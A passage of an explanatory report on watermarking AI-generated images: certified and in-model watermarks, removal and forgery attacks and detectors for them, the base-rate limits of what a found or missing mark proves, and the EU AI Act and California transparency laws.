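*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SleeperMark that shares two of its authors, considers deliberate removal. It first measured how large a change to the weights SleeperMark tolerates. A random change had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection noticeably suffered, but a change in the most damaging direction needed only 0.0003, one-thirtieth as much. This is a worst case, because finding that direction presumably requires the owner's verification test, which an attacker would not normally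 have. Still, it shows that surviving ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee that a watermark will survive deliberate removal.

Cert-LAS needs no trigger. During training, Qi and colleagues add random noise to the weights, with more noise in the layers that fine-tuning affects most, so that the mark has to work across many slightly different versions of the model. To check a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains a copy of its weights, adds noise in the same way, and tests whether the mark's average response is significantly stronger than in an unmarked model. Averaging over many noisy copies makes the response change only gradually as the weights change, so the researchers can prove that verification still works if an attacker's changes stay within a certain size.

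This guarantee is stronger than a list of failed attacks, but it covers only weight changes within that limit, and an attacker can make larger ones. Cert-LAS also requires access to the suspect model, so it can't be used on a picture of unknown origin.

Kung and colleagues returned to marking every picture in September 2026. AngelFingerprint trains a mark into the latent generator of an image editor, and the mark records the meaning of the user's instruction instead of a fixed signature. The extractor picked the right instruction out of 200 for 86% of edited pictures. The researchers gave the marked model the same structure as an unmarked one to thwart users who search for a watermarking component to remove. This makes the mark harder to cut out, but concealment alone doesn't protect it against further training, since the Duke attack worked without knowing what the mark looked like.

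## What removal means for tracing AI images

The Duke attack works without knowledge of the mark, but it needs the model's weights. A company that runs its generator as a service keeps the weights and gives users only pictures it has already marked, so anyone who wants to remove the mark has to do so one picture at a time.

Anyone with an open-weight model can retrain its decoder once, and almost every image it then produces will have no readable watermark. They can also share the altered decoder with people who could not have made it themselves. Hu and colleagues' result therefore applies to downloadable models and is not evidence against watermarks on a hosted service.

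Hosted watermarks have limits too. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) describes an earlier proof, known as "Watermarks in the Sand", that a strong enough attacker can always remove a watermark. The attacker makes many small edits to a picture and keeps only those that leave it looking good. These edits gradually change the picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. But the attacker has to repeat the process for every picture, which is a real burden for anyone who wants thousands of them.

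### What large services use

Rebuffi and colleagues cite Google's watermark, SynthID-Image, as one example of the industry's preference for post-hoc marks. A hosted service has little reason to choose another kind, because its users can't delete the marking step and a post-hoc mark in the pixels tends to survive edits better. In their tests on images from a diffusion model, such a mark kept 97% bit accuracy after combined edits, compared with 91% for the better of the two in-model versions. Its main drawback is speed, since marking the much smaller latent was up to 20 times faster.

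Meta's own use of Stable Signature is less clear. In its October 2023 post, Meta wrote only that it was exploring how it might use the research in its models.

Services can also attach signed metadata, a record of a picture's origin stored in the same file. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes the picture writes the record, computes a short digest of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. A forger without the key can't produce a valid record, and a changed picture no longer matches its digest.

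Metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so a screenshot copies the picture without it. A watermark survives a screenshot, but it holds far less information, and outsiders can't check it unless the company gives them access to a detector. The two methods fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both.

### What a found mark proves

At Meta's threshold, the detector would falsely flag only about 3 in 10 million unmarked images. The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how common AI images are. Suppose only one image in 1,000 on some platform comes from the marked model, and 90% of those carry a readable mark. Among a million images, the detector would correctly flag 900. At the looser Duke threshold, it would also flag about 220 unmarked images, so only about 80% of flagged images would be AI output. At Meta's threshold, the expected number of false alarms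 is 0.3, so a match is close to conclusive.

That calculation leaves out people who forge a mark. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, forged two watermarks, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, that a service hides in the random noise from which a picture starts. With only one marked picture and an unrelated generator, they could transfer the mark to a real photograph. The service would then flag the photograph as AI-made and, with Gaussian Shading, attribute it to an innocent customer. Adjusting the detection threshold did not solve the problem.

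When Stable Signature's encoder is public, anyone can run a real photograph through it and the watermarking decoder, which produces a nearly identical image that carries the watermark. The legislative analysis *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the same problem for AI image generators in general and compares it to using a copy machine. A user could discredit an authentic picture by giving it an AI watermark.

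A Stable Signature match is strong evidence that a picture passed through a particular decoder, but weaker evidence that the scene is invented. If the company released one copy of the decoder to everybody, a match can't identify a person, because all the users share a signature.

### What a missing mark proves

Let *a* be the share of all images that are AI-made and *r* the share of those that carry a readable mark. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the probability that an unmarked image is AI-made is

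P = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

The figures in the next table are invented, apart from the 6%. They assume 1,000 images, 500 AI-made and 500 real.

| AI images with a readable mark | AI images without one | Real images | Probability that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| 6% | 470 | 500 | 48% |

The last row assumes that every AI image comes from a model altered as in the Duke experiment, where more than 94% of images evaded detection. Without a detector, the estimated chance that any given image is AI-generated would be 50%. A negative result lowers that only to 48%, so running the detector adds little information.

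Even the 9% in the first row should be read with caution. The value of *r* covers every generator in use, including those that never had a watermark, so one generator that marks its images well can't raise it to 90% alone. It is also an average over all images, and disputed images aren't typical. Someone fabricating evidence for a court case or an election has a motive to remove the mark that someone making a birthday card lacks, so the lower rows are a better guide for a suspicious picture.

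Senator Becker, who wrote California's law on the subject, warned in his statement to the Assembly committee that visible labels "create a binary signal implying that unlabeled content is authentic". Hidden marks could have the same effect if platforms turn them into labels. An unlabeled fake becomes more convincing as honest users' pictures are labeled more reliably.

### Whether to mark open models anyway

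The best argument for in-model marks is that most people never modify the decoder, so a mark built into it labels their images automatically. This is useful to a platform that wants to label AI images in bulk, or to a developer who wants to keep AI images out of training data, because neither needs to catch every image.

The argument against relying on built-in watermarks is that a determined user can remove them. If one such user publishes an altered decoder and a popular image-making program adopts it, people who never meant to remove the watermark will make images without it. The number of skilled attackers is therefore a poor guide to the number of unmarked images. DISTSEAL can put the watermark in either of two locations, and the choice changes which alterations affect it, but the user controls the weights in both cases.

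An in-model watermark is useful for labeling ordinary traffic, where a mark on most pictures is much better than none, but its absence is very weak evidence that a particular contested picture is real.

### Whether removal leaves traces

Even if a picture has no watermark, an investigator might still be able to tell that someone had tampered with it. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested this for six methods that remove watermarks from finished pictures. Some add noise and use a diffusion model to rebuild the image, while others alter the pixels directly or make a long series of small edits. For each method, the researchers trained a detector to distinguish its output from clean images.

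When set to flag about 1% of clean images, each detector caught at least 99% of the output of the method it was trained on. A single detector for all six methods caught 97.6%. The researchers checked that differences in file format, metadata and file size did not explain the results. The clean images included some with ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression.

The researchers then counted a removal attack as fully successful if the picture lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and went undetected by the new detector. Of 750 pictures from five of the methods, one met all three conditions. An attacker can also tune pictures to fool a particular detector. When the researchers did this for one of the methods, it worked 99.97% of the time. But another detector, trained on the tuned pictures, separated them from clean ones perfectly.

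These results are encouraging for hosted services, where attackers have to work on finished pictures. But the detectors would be less useful to a platform than it might expect from the percentages. Each was trained on many examples of the removal method it was looking for, and the experiments don't show that it would recognize an unfamiliar method. A false alarm rate of 1% is also very high when altered images are rare. If one image in 1,000 has had its watermark removed, then among 100,000 images the detector would catch 99 of the 100 altered ones and wrongly flag 999 others, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing pictures to examine more closely, but not for labeling them automatically.

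Even when a detector correctly finds traces of removal software, they show only that the image was processed. They can't establish whether AI made it, because the same software also works on real photographs.

None of the six methods alters the generator, so the study does not cover the Duke attack, which retrains the decoder and needs no removal step afterward. Pictures from the retrained decoder could still carry some peculiarity of it, but nobody seems to have looked for one. There is some reason to expect a fainter trace. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealized assumptions, a remover leaves no trace if it keeps a picture's content and redraws the fine detail exactly as it would occur in clean images. The Duke attack pushes the decoder roughly in that direction, because its adversarial loss penalizes regular differences from real photographs. It surely falls short of the ideal,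 and an ordinary detector of AI images might still catch the decoder's pictures.

### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. The first amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from 2 August, according to the same firm's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

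Article 50 requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover Article 50, so a company can't avoid the duty by publishing its model's weights. It is less clear how robust such a company's marks must be. The company could cite the Duke attack as evidence that a mark that survives retraining isn't yet feasible. A regulator could accept that and still object to a mark that users can turn off by deleting one line of code, since better methods exist.

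On 10 June, the European Commission announced the final version of a code of practice, which it describes as a set of practical steps for meeting the Act's transparency duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, so the developer of an open-weight model may decline to sign it, but is still bound by Article 50.

### The California rules

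California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect in August 2026. It requires a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. According to the official digest of a 2025 amendment, reproduced by CalMatters, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

California revised the Act almost at once through SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users and now covers any generative system publicly accessible in California. This brings in many smaller developers, presumably including those who release open-weight models.

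The revised law still requires a disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and now also requires it to be hard to tamper with. According to Morrison Foerster, the phrase "to the extent technically feasible" now qualifies the duty to include a disclosure at all. Unless the phrase also qualifies the permanence requirement, a developer who relied on Stable Signature would have trouble complying, because Hu and colleagues removed the watermark quickly.

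Stable Signature would have difficulty meeting the law's disclosure requirement even if nobody could remove it. The disclosure has to give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. A fixed 48-bit signature is the same in every image the model makes, so it can identify the model but can't record when someone made a particular image. An open-weight developer would need to add something else, most likely metadata, which the user's own software would have to write.

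The Act also deals with people who alter a model. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has made a system noncompliant has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. But the provider has no duty to monitor or investigate licensees. Someone who downloads a model anonymously and retrains the decoder is unlikely to receive a notice.

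Sharing the altered model is riskier. Under the 2025 amendment, as Mayer Brown (2025) describes it, hosting platforms must not knowingly make available generative systems that lack the required disclosures. The rule applies from 1 January 2027. It could slow the spread of altered decoders, but a host that doesn't know about the alteration does not break it.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" among the new protections. This seems to refer to a much narrower provision in AB 2713, another bill of the same day. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), forbids large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content, "to the extent technically feasible". It does not mention users who remove a watermark before they upload a picture.

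From January 2027, AB 2713 also requires large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users. They may ignore data that doesn't follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA metadata should qualify, but a signature that only its maker's private extractor can read probably doesn't, so a platform could comply without checking for it.
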